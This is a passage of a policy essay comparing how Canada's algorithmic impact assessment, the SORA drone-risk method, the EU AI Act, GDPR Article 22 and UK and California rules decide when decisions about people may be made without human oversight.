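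Departments complete the assessment at the start of the design phase, when much is unknown, and again before launch, when they should know more. Because of the second assessment, telling departments to score unknown risks as low is less harmful than it looks, but it is hard to see a good reason for it. Telling them to give unknown risks the highest score would be a simple fix and give them a reason to find out more.

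Even when the facts are known, the answers can require judgement. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticised the Canadian questionnaire for seemingly subjective yes/no questions with no room to elaborate, including "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" The government's 2025 update partly addressed this by adding more detailed questions and more space for explanation. A department that wants to launch its system still has an incentive to choose the lower-scoring answer. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of government AI systems, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out.

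Peer review is the main outside check. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* says reviewers should first compare the department's answers with the available information to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers need at least five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of education and experience. The department must publish their review, or a plain-language summary, before the system launches. At Level IV, reviewers must produce at least two independent reports.

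These rules would catch some bad scoring. An expert still has to examine the answers at Level II, so if the benefits agency dropped from Level III to Level II, someone outside the project would look at the claimed safeguards. But the department chooses the reviewer and may pay for the work, which the guide lists as a possible conflict of interest. The reviewer does not have to reproduce the system's outputs, and the department can reject recommendations if it gives reasons. Level I has no peer review, so if a department wrongly scores its system at 25% or less, no reviewer has a chance to catch the mistake.

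The approvals have a similar weakness. Level III systems need approval from a more senior official than Level II systems, so lowering the score from Level III to Level II removes both the caseworker's final decision and the deputy head's signature. A department that uses mitigation to lower its score this way therefore gets less scrutiny when it arguably needs more.

### Three published assessments

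Departments must publish their results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool used in employment insurance gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. This puts the tool at Level I, so its decisions need no direct human involvement. An immigration assessment by IRCC (2023), the federal immigration department, has a raw score of 52, a mitigation score of 35 and a rating of Level II. Another employment insurance tool helps staff prioritise claims whose recalculation is likely to change someone's benefit. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw score of 27 and a rating of Level II.

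In all three cases the current score equals the raw score, so none of the departments received the deduction. The systems qualified for the lighter rules on human involvement because their raw scores were low. Three cases are too few to show how often the deduction matters, but they suggest that a regulator should check the risk answers at least as carefully as the mitigation answers.

The employment insurance tool with 30 points is at Level I, while the one with 27 is at Level II, probably because the departments used different versions of the questionnaire. If the percentage bands were the same, the maximum score must have been nearly 118 or more for the first tool and about 108 or less for the second. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports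 that the Canadian team calls the assessment a work in progress. Revising the tool is sensible, but it means that outsiders can learn little from a raw score unless they know the maximum that applied at the time.

### Scoring a drone flight

In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the campaign group AIGS Canada asks Canada to adopt safeguards comparable to those in aviation and nuclear power, where safety rules are stricter. Aviation regulators already use a method for drones that takes mitigation into account before setting requirements.

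The method is called SORA, and its current edition is JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). JARUS is an international group of experts, mostly from aviation authorities, that drafts common rules for unmanned aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the EU version in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). It applies to flights that fall outside the rules for simple, low-risk drones but do not need the full certification required for the riskiest ones. SORA's levels determine how demanding the safety requirements are and how much proof the operator must supply. They do not directly determine whether a flight needs a pilot, and SORA is not a rule about AI.

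SORA begins with a target of fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the drone's flight. For collisions with manned aircraft, the limit is one per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace and one per billion where air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, from the UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, explains that JARUS chose these figures so that drones would pose no more risk to third parties than manned aviation does.

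Take a delivery drone up to 3 metres across, with a top speed of up to 35 metres per second, flying over a suburb with between 500 and 5,000 people per square kilometre. The scoring then works like this:

1. *Ground risk before safeguards.* The operator looks up the drone's size and speed and the number of people below in a table, which gives a score from 1 to 10. This drone gets a 6.
2. *Deductions.* The operator subtracts one or two points for each accepted mitigation, such as a parachute, or restrictions that keep the drone away from people. A point usually stands for a reduction in risk of about 90%.
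3. *Air risk.* The airspace has a class from *a*, where manned aircraft are extremely rare, to *d*, where encounters are most likely. The operator may lower the class, for instance by flying only at certain times. Suppose the result is class *b*.
4. *Assurance level.* A second table combines the final ground score with the remaining air risk to give a level from I to VI. With a ground score of 6 and class *b*, the level is V.
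5. *Requirements.* The level sets the standard for 17 safety objectives, covering matters such as maintenance, crew training and recovery from human error. At Level I, the operator need not show the authority that it meets nine of them. At Level VI, it must meet all 17 to the highest standard.

Between the last two steps, the operator must also show that the drone will stay within its planned area. This requirement can become stricter as the assurance level falls. An operator that earned a low level for a flight over empty fields may therefore need stronger containment if a crowded town borders the fields.

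### How proof changes the score

SORA's greatest advantage over the Canadian questionnaire is that it credits a safeguard for both its quality and the proof behind it. EASA calls the quality "integrity" and the strength of the proof "assurance", and the lower of the two determines how much the safeguard counts. In general, low assurance requires only the operator's declaration that the safeguard works, medium assurance also requires supporting evidence, and high assurance requires the authority or a body it designates to verify the claim.

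Suppose the delivery drone has an excellent parachute. The same parachute leads to three different outcomes:

| Proof that the parachute works | Deduction | Final ground risk | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's declaration | 0 | 6 | V |
| Declaration backed by evidence | 1 | 5 | IV |
| Official verification | 2 | 4 | III |

At Level V, the drone's design needs a type certificate, the formal approval of an aircraft design. At Level III, the authority may accept a statement from the designer. That statement is not enough for the parachute, because a two-point deduction for a parachute always requires a verification report from EASA. The safeguard that lowers the level therefore has to meet a higher standard of proof than the lower level otherwise requires. Canada has no equivalent requirement for its 62 mitigation points, although departments must be ready to produce documents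 on request and peer reviewers may ask for them.

SORA also limits what mitigation can achieve. Keeping people away cannot lower the ground score below the value for an area with no bystanders. In class *d* airspace, the assurance level is VI however low the ground risk, so a parachute cannot compensate for the danger of hitting an airliner. For the largest drones above the densest crowds, the table has no starting score, and the operator has to turn to full certification. In the Canadian total, by contrast, a low score in one area can offset a high score in another.

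SORA uses cautious assumptions where there is uncertainty. An operator whose route crosses areas with different population densities must score the risk using the most crowded area, and must use the drone's maximum possible speed even if the operator plans to fly slowly. The authority can raise the air risk class if local conditions make the standard class too low. These rules are much safer than giving an unknown risk the lowest score.

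The operator may also lower the air risk by one class, though never to class *a*, if the pilot keeps the drone in sight or observers in contact with the pilot watch the sky around it. For a drone with a ground score of 4, moving from class *c* to class *b* lowers the assurance level from IV to III. The authorisation covers only flights that meet its conditions, so an operator that relied on human observation to reach the lower level must keep it in place. The benefits agency, by contrast, would stop having caseworkers make the decisions after reaching Level II.

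SORA achieves this precision partly by scoring deaths among people who are not involved in the flight and excluding privacy, financial loss and environmental damage. EASA points out that deaths are clearly defined and almost never go unreported. Wrong refusals of income support are harder to count, because a family may not know that the refusal was wrong or may not appeal. There is also no agreed maximum number of wrong refusals per million decisions, although a legislature could set one. The Canadian questionnaire is vague partly because its single score is meant to cover rights, dignity, health and income.

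The questionnaire is also much cheaper to use. A small team in a department can answer its 106 questions, while the EU's amended drone guidance is 204 pages long. Requiring verified proof for every safeguard in a minor government tool would waste money, and SORA does not require it for low-risk flights. The expense is easier to justify when a safeguard is the reason for removing a person from decisions about someone's income.

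### Should safeguards lower the tier?

The case for counting mitigation before scoring risk is that two systems with the same purpose can pose very different risks. One benefits agency may test its data, explain every refusal and correct mistakes within a day, while another does none of this. Giving both the same oversight duties wastes caseworkers' time at the careful agency and gives the careless one no reason to improve. Applicants may also benefit if the careful agency can move its caseworkers from routine approvals to contested cases.

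The drawback of scoring risk after mitigation is that the tier depends on promised safeguards. Under the Canadian rules, a project's level changes only when its department completes a new assessment, so if a safeguard stops working after launch, the requirement for a human decision does not automatically return. A tier based only on the system's use is harder to manipulate and does not change when a safeguard fails. The EU's AI Act mostly takes this approach by classifying systems according to their purpose, but this means it treats careful and careless agencies the same way.

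Letting mitigation lower the tier may also swap a safeguard that works for one that works less well. In the earlier example, the benefits system made 500 serious errors a year by itself and about 400 with caseworkers. Suppose that better data checks reduce the system's own errors by 15%, and that the agency earns a lower tier for this and removes the caseworkers:

| Arrangement | Serious errors a year |
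|---|---|
| Caseworkers, no new checks | about 400 |
| New checks, no caseworkers | 425 |
| New checks and caseworkers | about 355 |

Applicants are slightly worse off than before, even though the agency has adopted a useful safeguard. The new checks would have to prevent more than 20% of the system's errors to make up for the loss of the caseworkers. Canada's 15% deduction is a scoring convention, not an estimate of errors prevented, so a real safeguard might prevent a much larger or smaller share. Neither the Canadian score nor SORA's general table would show that applicants are worse off, because that depends on how many errors these particular caseworkers catch.

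On balance, mitigation should be able to lower a tier, but only when the regulator has evidence about the risk that remains without human oversight. SORA comes closer to that standard than Canada does because it matches each safeguard to a specific danger and gives no credit for unproven claims. Canada could move closer without rewriting its questionnaire. If a system falls below Level III only because of the mitigation deduction, the department could keep following the Level III approval rules until a peer reviewer has tested the safeguards behind that deduction. The deputy head could then sign off on removing the human decision-maker.

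## When does the EU AI Act lift the human oversight duty?

The EU AI Act lifts the human oversight duty only if the system's task is too minor to influence decisions, if another law applies instead, or if the system reached the market early enough to be exempt. Good safeguards do not move a system out of the high-risk tier, because the Act assigns the tier by intended purpose. A benefits system that wrongly refuses one applicant in a million is in the same tier as one that wrongly refuses one in fifty. In Canada, by contrast, a department with enough mitigation points can lower a system's level by one and remove the human decision-maker.

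None of this applies yet: the rules begin in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for regulated products.

A system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation, so the provider has some control over the system's risk tier. The European Commission tries to limit this control in its draft guidelines of May 2026. Under these guidelines, a provider that markets a general-purpose system as suitable for almost anything and gives examples from recruitment cannot avoid the high-risk tier by excluding recruitment in its terms of service. A deployer can also become a provider by changing a system's purpose, for instance by using an ordinary chatbot to decide benefit claims.

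### What counts as an acceptable residual risk?

Residual risk matters only once a system is in the high-risk tier. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures against them throughout the system's life. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable" before the provider may sell the system. The provider must still comply with Article 14 however small the residual risk is, although a small risk may justify lighter oversight measures.

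The Act does not define "acceptable". Suppose the benefits system makes 500 serious errors a year by itself. Better name matching would prevent 200 of them cheaply, and a €5 million redesign would prevent another ten. Whether the provider has done enough depends on how one reads the word:

| Reading of "acceptable" | What the provider must do | Errors left | Can it sell the system? |
|---|---|---|---|
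| As low as technically possible | Both changes | 290 | Yes |
| As low as is reasonable given the cost | Name matching only | 300 | Yes |
| Below a fixed limit, say 200 | More than it knows how to do | 290 | No |
| Better than people without AI, who make 6,000 | Nothing | 500 | Yes |

Comparing a system's risk with that of people working without it is the most generous reading and the hardest to reconcile with the text. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", so a provider could not skip a cheap fix because caseworkers would do worse without the system. Technical feasibility cannot be the whole test either. A system could be as good as current technology allows and still be too dangerous to sell, and the requirement of acceptability would add nothing if it did not exclude such a system.

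The dispute over cost is harder to settle. The European Parliament's 2023 negotiating text required the residual risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", which would have allowed providers to weigh costs against benefits. The final Act omits "reasonably" but still requires providers to strike an appropriate balance when they choose measures. Read strictly, it would force the provider to spend €5 million to prevent ten errors a year, even though the same money might prevent far more harm elsewhere. A looser reading would let a provider decide how much weight to give an applicant's rent money without giving applicants a say.

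The Act sets no fixed limit, although one would be easiest to check. It does require providers to test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have set in advance. An authority could therefore at least ask the benefits provider what error rate it chose to tolerate and why.

The official standards and guidelines that would clarify "acceptable" are late, so for now each provider will have to interpret the word itself. Most of the standards, which would give providers a presumption of compliance, are unfinished. According to European Parliament Research, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management. The Commission must still publish guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including Article 9.

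The circularity problem arises again here. Article 9 lets providers use control measures for risks that they cannot eliminate through design, and a caseworker's review could clearly be one of those measures. An authority would therefore need the error figures both with and without that review.

### The four conditions in Article 6(3)

The main way out of the high-risk tier is Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter. It applies only to Annex III uses, not to AI in regulated products. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions. The Commission's examples suggest roughly the following division at the benefits agency:

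| Condition | Would probably qualify | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting applications by type of benefit | Labelling evidence as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Making a caseworker's finished letter clearer | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Showing auditors that one office refuses unusually often | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new outcome |
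| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions on income support | Recommending a decision on one applicant |

The European Commission describes these conditions as exhaustive and wants providers to interpret them narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Whether the system poses a significant risk is not assessed separately. A provider therefore doesn't have to prove that a document sorter is safe, and a decision system stays in the high-risk tier even if its provider proves it is safe.

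Article 6(3) begins by describing an exempt system as one that does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The Commission wants providers to interpret all four conditions for exemption accordingly, which comes close to adding another test. For example, a system that sorts applications would perform a narrow task but have a very large influence on decisions if it put some applications in a queue nobody reads.

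The condition on improving human work raises a similar difficulty. The Commission accepts tools that flag errors in finished work, but also holds that an improvement should not change anyone's rights or economic position. If a tool flags a caseworker's mistake in adding up an applicant's income, correcting it may well change the payment. The condition on patterns fits this case better in one respect, since it lets a person revise the original decision after a proper review. But it covers only comparisons with earlier decisions, and a single arithmetic error is not a pattern. The final guidelines should settle which tools of this kind qualify.

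In the Commission's view, adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk tier. A tool that ranks job candidates therefore remains high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking, because its scores are a main input to their decisions. This fits the evidence on automation bias, since a ranking may still influence recruiters who are free to disagree with it.

The guidelines still appeared to be in draft at the start of December 2026. The Commission had extended its consultation on them to 23 July and, according to Secure Privacy (2026), a company that sells compliance tools, intended to adopt a final version by the end of the year. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation even though it is not binding, so a provider that departs from it will need well-reasoned documentation.

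### Where the line falls in recruitment

A small change in what hiring software does can determine whether it is high-risk. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications for a job description, and the software only turns them into prose, the Commission regards the task as narrow and procedural. If the software itself generates the required qualifications from a general description of the job, it is high-risk. The two versions might produce identical advertisements, but the second helps determine who can get the job, and a made-up degree requirement could exclude many capable people.

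A tool for checking applicants can be exempt if it looks up a lawyer's membership number in the bar association's register and returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", but not if it combines employment history, financial records and online activity into a "low", "medium" or "high" risk label. The membership check can still do harm, because a typing error in the register might make a qualified lawyer look like a fraud. In the Commission's example, staff follow up any problem by hand. Without that step, the tool would in effect reject people, and the case for exempting it would be much weaker.

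The exemption is hardest to judge for CV software. The Commission exempts a system that recognises the information in CVs and organises it in a database that recruiters can search. It treats a system as high-risk if it searches websites and CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria, such as years of experience, and produces a shortlist. In both cases a recruiter chooses the criteria and software finds the people who match. The second system seems to be high-risk because it selects candidates, whereas the first only makes their details easier to find. That distinction works for a plain keyword search but becomes doubtful once the database sorts its results by relevance, because a recruiter with 400 applications may look only at the first page of results.

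Scheduling interviews and sending acknowledgement emails are easier cases. They are part of recruitment but don't affect who gets the job, so they qualify for the filter. Some tools don't need the filter because they fall outside Annex III, such as software that helps a candidate tailor a CV to a vacancy. The candidate controls that software, and the employer never sees its recommendations.

### Profiling and combined systems

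The filter does not apply to a system that profiles people, even if the system meets one of the four conditions. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, reliability, economic situation or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using their age to predict whether they will repay a loan is.

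The profiling exclusion protects everyone whose data the system evaluates, including staff. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring patterns, which would normally meet the condition on patterns. If the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who interview candidates, the company is profiling those recruiters and the tool does not qualify for the exemption. A similar audit on anonymised data can qualify.

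This rule probably means that the filter cannot exempt any tool the benefits agency uses to assess an applicant's finances. The system that decides whether to pay would fail the four conditions anyway. A smaller tool that estimates how likely an applicant's income is to change would not be exempt either, even if its provider called the estimate preparation for the caseworker, because it is a prediction about one person's economic situation.

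Dividing a system into small parts does not lift the oversight duty either, because the Commission assesses AI components that jointly influence a decision about someone as one system. It applies the same principle to AI agents that act together. The tool that turns scanned benefit forms into text has a good claim to exemption if caseworkers read the text and decide the application. If the text goes straight into the system that decides the application, both are probably parts of one high-risk system. Freshfields, a law firm, describes the remaining exemption as a limited carve-out for components that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

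### What an exempt provider still has to do

The provider itself decides whether the filter applies. It must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, and register the system in an EU database. The assessment has to cover:

- the intended purpose;
- why the system would otherwise be high-risk;
- which of the four conditions it meets, and why;
- why it does not perform profiling.

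A market surveillance authority, the public body that checks products after they go on sale, can ask for this assessment at any time. Nobody has to approve it first.

The exemption removes much more than human oversight. The provider no longer needs the risk management process of Article 9, so it does not have to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The deployer no longer has to assign competent people to oversee the system or, in the case of some deployers, assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using it. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission is consulting on a template for that assessment until 15 January 2027. A deployer whose provider has successfully claimed the exemption would not have to complete the template.

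The Digital Omnibus on AI, officially the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the duty to register but shortens the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system not to be high-risk, or list the member states where it is available. They must still name the condition they rely on, so an outsider can learn that a provider claims its CV tool performs a "narrow procedural task", but not how the provider reached that conclusion. The full reasoning remains in a file that authorities can request. The change seems to save providers little work, since they have to write the assessment anyway.

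### Products, equivalent laws and older systems

AI in a regulated product is high-risk if the product needs a safety assessment by an outside body and the AI is either a safety component of the product or the product itself. The 2026 amendment clarifies what counts as a safety component. A component has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or similar aims unrelated to safety does not qualify.

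An AI system counts as a safety component, whatever its purpose, if a malfunction could be dangerous. For example, a lift might use AI to predict which floors will be busy. This saves passengers time and has no safety function, so the AI would normally fall outside the high-risk tier. But if a fault in it could move the lift while the doors are open, it is a safety component. The change therefore gives providers a clearer exemption for harmless features, but they cannot get one by describing a dangerous feature as a convenience.

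The total effect on products is uncertain because the other half of the test, the outside assessment, is also in dispute. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) calls the Commission's draft reading of that requirement expansive and predicts that it will bring in substantially more systems. The amendment, adopted after the draft, narrows the test slightly by leaving out products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

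The Commission can limit the duties in Articles 9 to 15, including those on acceptable residual risk and human oversight (Article 14), where product law gives equivalent protection. It cannot do so if the overall level of protection would fall, and either the Parliament or the Council can block a proposed limitation. The power does not cover Article 26, which requires deployers to assign people to oversight. A hospital might therefore still have to appoint someone to oversee an AI medical device whose manufacturer no longer had to follow Article 14. The hospital would then depend on medical device law to make the device equally easy to oversee.

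The European Parliament and Council moved machinery out of the group of products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect Article 14, so manufacturers should still have to design AI-controlled machines that people can oversee. The amendment does not require the Commission to carry over Article 26. Employers have other duties under workplace safety law, which may or may not require the same supervision of AI.

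A system can also be exempt because of its age, regardless of its risk. The high-risk rules will not cover a system that is already on the market when they begin to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption extends to new copies of the same type and model. If a company starts selling a CV-ranking tool in November 2027, it could still sell that tool to private employers in 2031 without meeting Article 14. The benefits agency must comply by 2030, because the deadline for public authorities also covers older systems.

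The delay gives providers time to adapt, but the exemption for older designs is hard to defend as risk-based regulation. It rewards a provider for launching just before the deadline and then leaving the design unchanged. A competitor that redesigns its ranking tool to make it fairer could become subject to all the duties.

### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) makes the oversight duty stricter for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, gait or other bodily features with a database. Two people must separately confirm each match before the deployer acts on it.

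How much a second person helps depends heavily on how "separately" the two people judge the match. Suppose a camera system produces 100 false matches, and each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of them. If their mistakes are independent, only four false matches get past both reviewers. If both study the same blurred image and are fooled by the same resemblance, 20 get through, as many as with one reviewer. The Act does not require the two people to use different evidence. A sensible deployer would still hide the first reviewer's answer from the second and give at least one of them evidence other than the image.

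The Act lifts the requirement for a second check in police, migration, border and asylum uses where the law treats that check as disproportionate. Police may need to act on a match within seconds, and a second reviewer may not be available at night. But a false match in these fields can lead to an arrest. A legislature can apply the exception to a whole class of uses without evidence that the system is accurate or that one reviewer is enough.

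The exception removes a second opinion where lawmakers consider the delay or expense too great, but an authority that relies on it must still follow the rest of Article 14. Article 26 also bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match found in recorded footage, so the exception does not permit fully automatic arrests. Lawmakers would have a stronger case for the exception if they published how often second reviewers overturn the first.

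A system that falls outside the definition is also exempt from the two-person rule. An airport gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in the passport's chip only verifies identity, so the rule does not apply. The rule does apply if the gate also searches a criminal database for that face. Software that follows a person through a station by their red scarf is exempt because it uses no biometric data, though it could easily lead police to the wrong person.

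### Is the filter too narrow or too easy to claim?

The complaint that the filter is too narrow comes mainly from business. Modulos, which sells AI compliance software, finds that the draft guidelines reach further than Annex III first suggested. It argues that the treatment of profiling practically rules out the filter for systems that assess students' educational paths. Modulos also accepts that many support tools remain outside the high-risk tier, so its complaint is more about particular sectors than the filter as a whole.

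A more basic objection is that the filter depends on a system's task, which is only a rough guide to the harm it can do, and takes no account of how well the system works. The benefits system that makes 500 serious errors a year would still be high-risk if it made only five. A tool that misreads the income on 2% of 100,000 scanned forms would put wrong figures in 2,000 files, yet it might still qualify as performing a narrow procedural task if caseworkers made the decisions from those files. The caseworkers would catch some of the mistakes, but perhaps not many if they never looked at the original forms.

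It is, however, a guide that outsiders can check. An authority can usually tell whether a product ranks people from its description and a short demonstration. To verify an error rate, it would need the provider's data, an independent set of correct answers and a lot of time. A filter based on performance would also give providers a reason to choose flattering tests. The Commission has some room to respond to evidence, since it can change the four conditions or add new ones by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. A carefully limited condition for systems with independently verified results would answer the objection better than a loose reading of "preparatory".

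The opposite complaint is that self-assessment makes the exemption too easy to claim. The provider saves money if it concludes that its system is exempt, and nobody checks that conclusion before launch. It can describe a ranking as "organising applications" and register it as a narrow procedural task. The Commission only encourages deployers to look the system up in the database, and they have little reason to question an entry that also frees them from duties. Authorities can correct and penalise a wrong classification only if they notice it.

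Civil society groups have made a similar complaint about the Act's rules for the most advanced AI models, which are separate from the filter. In an open letter that Uuk describes, they object that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

One argument for self-assessment is that prior approval for every interview scheduler and duplicate detector would be slow, and authorities would learn very little from it. Providers also have to write down their reasoning before launch, which makes a dishonest claim riskier than staying silent. Both arguments are fair for simple tools but weaker for software that handles CVs or benefit files, where a small change in function can make an exempt tool high-risk.

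The filter can be both too narrow and too easy to claim, because a narrow rule restrains only the providers who apply it honestly. Easy self-assessment is the more serious problem. A provider that pays for oversight its system may not need has reason to object, whereas applicants who lose a safeguard to a wrongly claimed filter don't know they were entitled to it. Restoring the requirement to publish a summary of reasons would need only a paragraph from providers, and would let rejected candidates, journalists and competitors spot claims that make no sense.

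## When may a decision about a person be made without a human?

The AI Act's oversight rules do not apply until 2027 and 2028, but Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has restricted decisions made by software alone since May 2018. It covers serious decisions about people, whatever technology produces them, and none of its exceptions requires the risk to be low. Legislators elsewhere have chosen other conditions: a right to challenge the decision, proof that the tool works, a low risk score for the individual case, or an outcome that favours the applicant.

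### Article 22 and its exceptions

Article 22(1), as reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing income support clearly does. Recommending a film clearly doesn't. An organisation may still automate such a decision in three situations:

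- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a summary by Ireland's Data Protection Commission, states that the safeguards "may" include human intervention, which is accurate only where a law authorises the automation. In that case the legislature chooses the safeguards, and Article 22 does not list human intervention as a minimum. An automated decision may use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law.

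The benefits agency has no contract with its applicants, and someone who needs the money for rent is hardly free to refuse consent. The agency would therefore need a statute permitting automation. Even then, it would have to comply with the AI Act's oversight duty from August 2030, because permission to automate under another law does not remove that duty.

### When a score counts as a decision

Organisations used to be able to avoid Article 22 easily by having one company calculate a score and another act on it. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) largely put an end to this in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavourable assessment from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at it, SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its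 method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also maintained that the lender had made the decision.

The legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023) divides the test into three conditions: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects. Only the first was really in dispute. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons). Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation of the score, because the lender would have been unable to give one and SCHUFA, which could, would not have made a decision.

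The judgment therefore applies to some arrangements with a human in the loop. Suppose the benefits agency buys an eligibility score from a contractor, and its caseworkers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants who score below 40. Although the caseworkers sign each refusal, the contractor has probably made an automated decision under Article 22. If the caseworkers read the files and refused only 60 of the 100, the contractor probably would not have made one. The CJEU set no percentage, so nobody knows where the threshold lies between those two figures.

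The court also settled that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so people don't have to invoke it to be protected, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains. This matters a lot for applicants who never find out that software decided their case.

The CJEU sent the case back to the administrative court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption for credit scoring was valid. In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU ruled that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

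### The pending amendment

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The proposal is part of a Digital Omnibus that is separate from the AI amendments of July 2026 and is not yet law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes two changes. The article would list the situations in which automated decisions are lawful, instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

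The second change is more important. A bank that automates loan decisions today must explain why automation is necessary when loan officers have long made those decisions. Under the Commission's wording, the existence of loan officers would no longer count against the bank. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal abandons the model of a prohibition with limited exceptions. The objection has some force after SCHUFA, because a general prohibition puts the burden of justification on the organisation.

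According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the first compromise text in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, dropped the rewrite and left Article 22 unchanged. A Council draft of 21 May 2026 reopened the article. That draft kept the article worded as a right, along with the three exceptions and the right to human intervention, but governments were still working out how to test whether a contract makes automation necessary.

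The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* notes that the final talks cannot start before then. A draft report from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions in an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The current Article 22 applies in full until the two sides agree.

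### The UK allows automation first and review afterwards

Article 22 still applies in the EU, but the United Kingdom has replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced the new articles, which have been in force since 5 February 2026.

The new articles reverse the default by letting an organisation make a significant decision by software alone, without consent, a contract or a specific authorising law, as long as it has an ordinary lawful basis for using the data. It must then tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data. An organisation also may not automate a significant decision if its only basis for using the data is one of the "recognised legitimate interests", a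 new list of purposes that the Act approves in advance.

These rules do not apply to a decision if a person had "meaningful" involvement in it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider how far the organisation reached the decision by profiling. This is similar to SCHUFA but less firm, because profiling is one factor among several. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, promised in June 2025 to update its guidance on automated decisions and to write a statutory code of practice. Clear guidance would help, because even someone who only glances at a file is involved in some sense.

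The UK approach moves human review from before the decision to afterwards, and gives it only to people who ask. Some arithmetic shows how much this depends on people asking. Suppose 300 of the benefits agency's 500 yearly errors are wrong refusals. Caseworkers who check every file beforehand and catch 40% of errors would prevent 120 of them. Now suppose the agency drops that check, and reviewers correct 80% of the wrong refusals that families challenge:

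| Share of wrongly refused families who challenge | Wrong refusals corrected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 24 |
| 20% | 48 |
| 50% | 120 |

Half of the families would have to challenge their refusals to match the old check, and even then each would have waited for the money. The 80% is plausible. A reviewer who hears from the applicant has information the system lacked, and in the radiology research, giving reviewers such information was the best-supported way to make human review more useful. Reviewers who see only challenged refusals also have fewer chances to overturn correct decisions. But people who are ill, struggle with official letters or fear the authorities are less likely to challenge a refusal, and a wrong refusal may hurt them most.

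### California lets businesses choose between an opt-out, an appeal and proof

In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted regulations that include rules on automated decision-making technology. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with those rules. The rules cover larger private businesses, not public agencies, and apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare.

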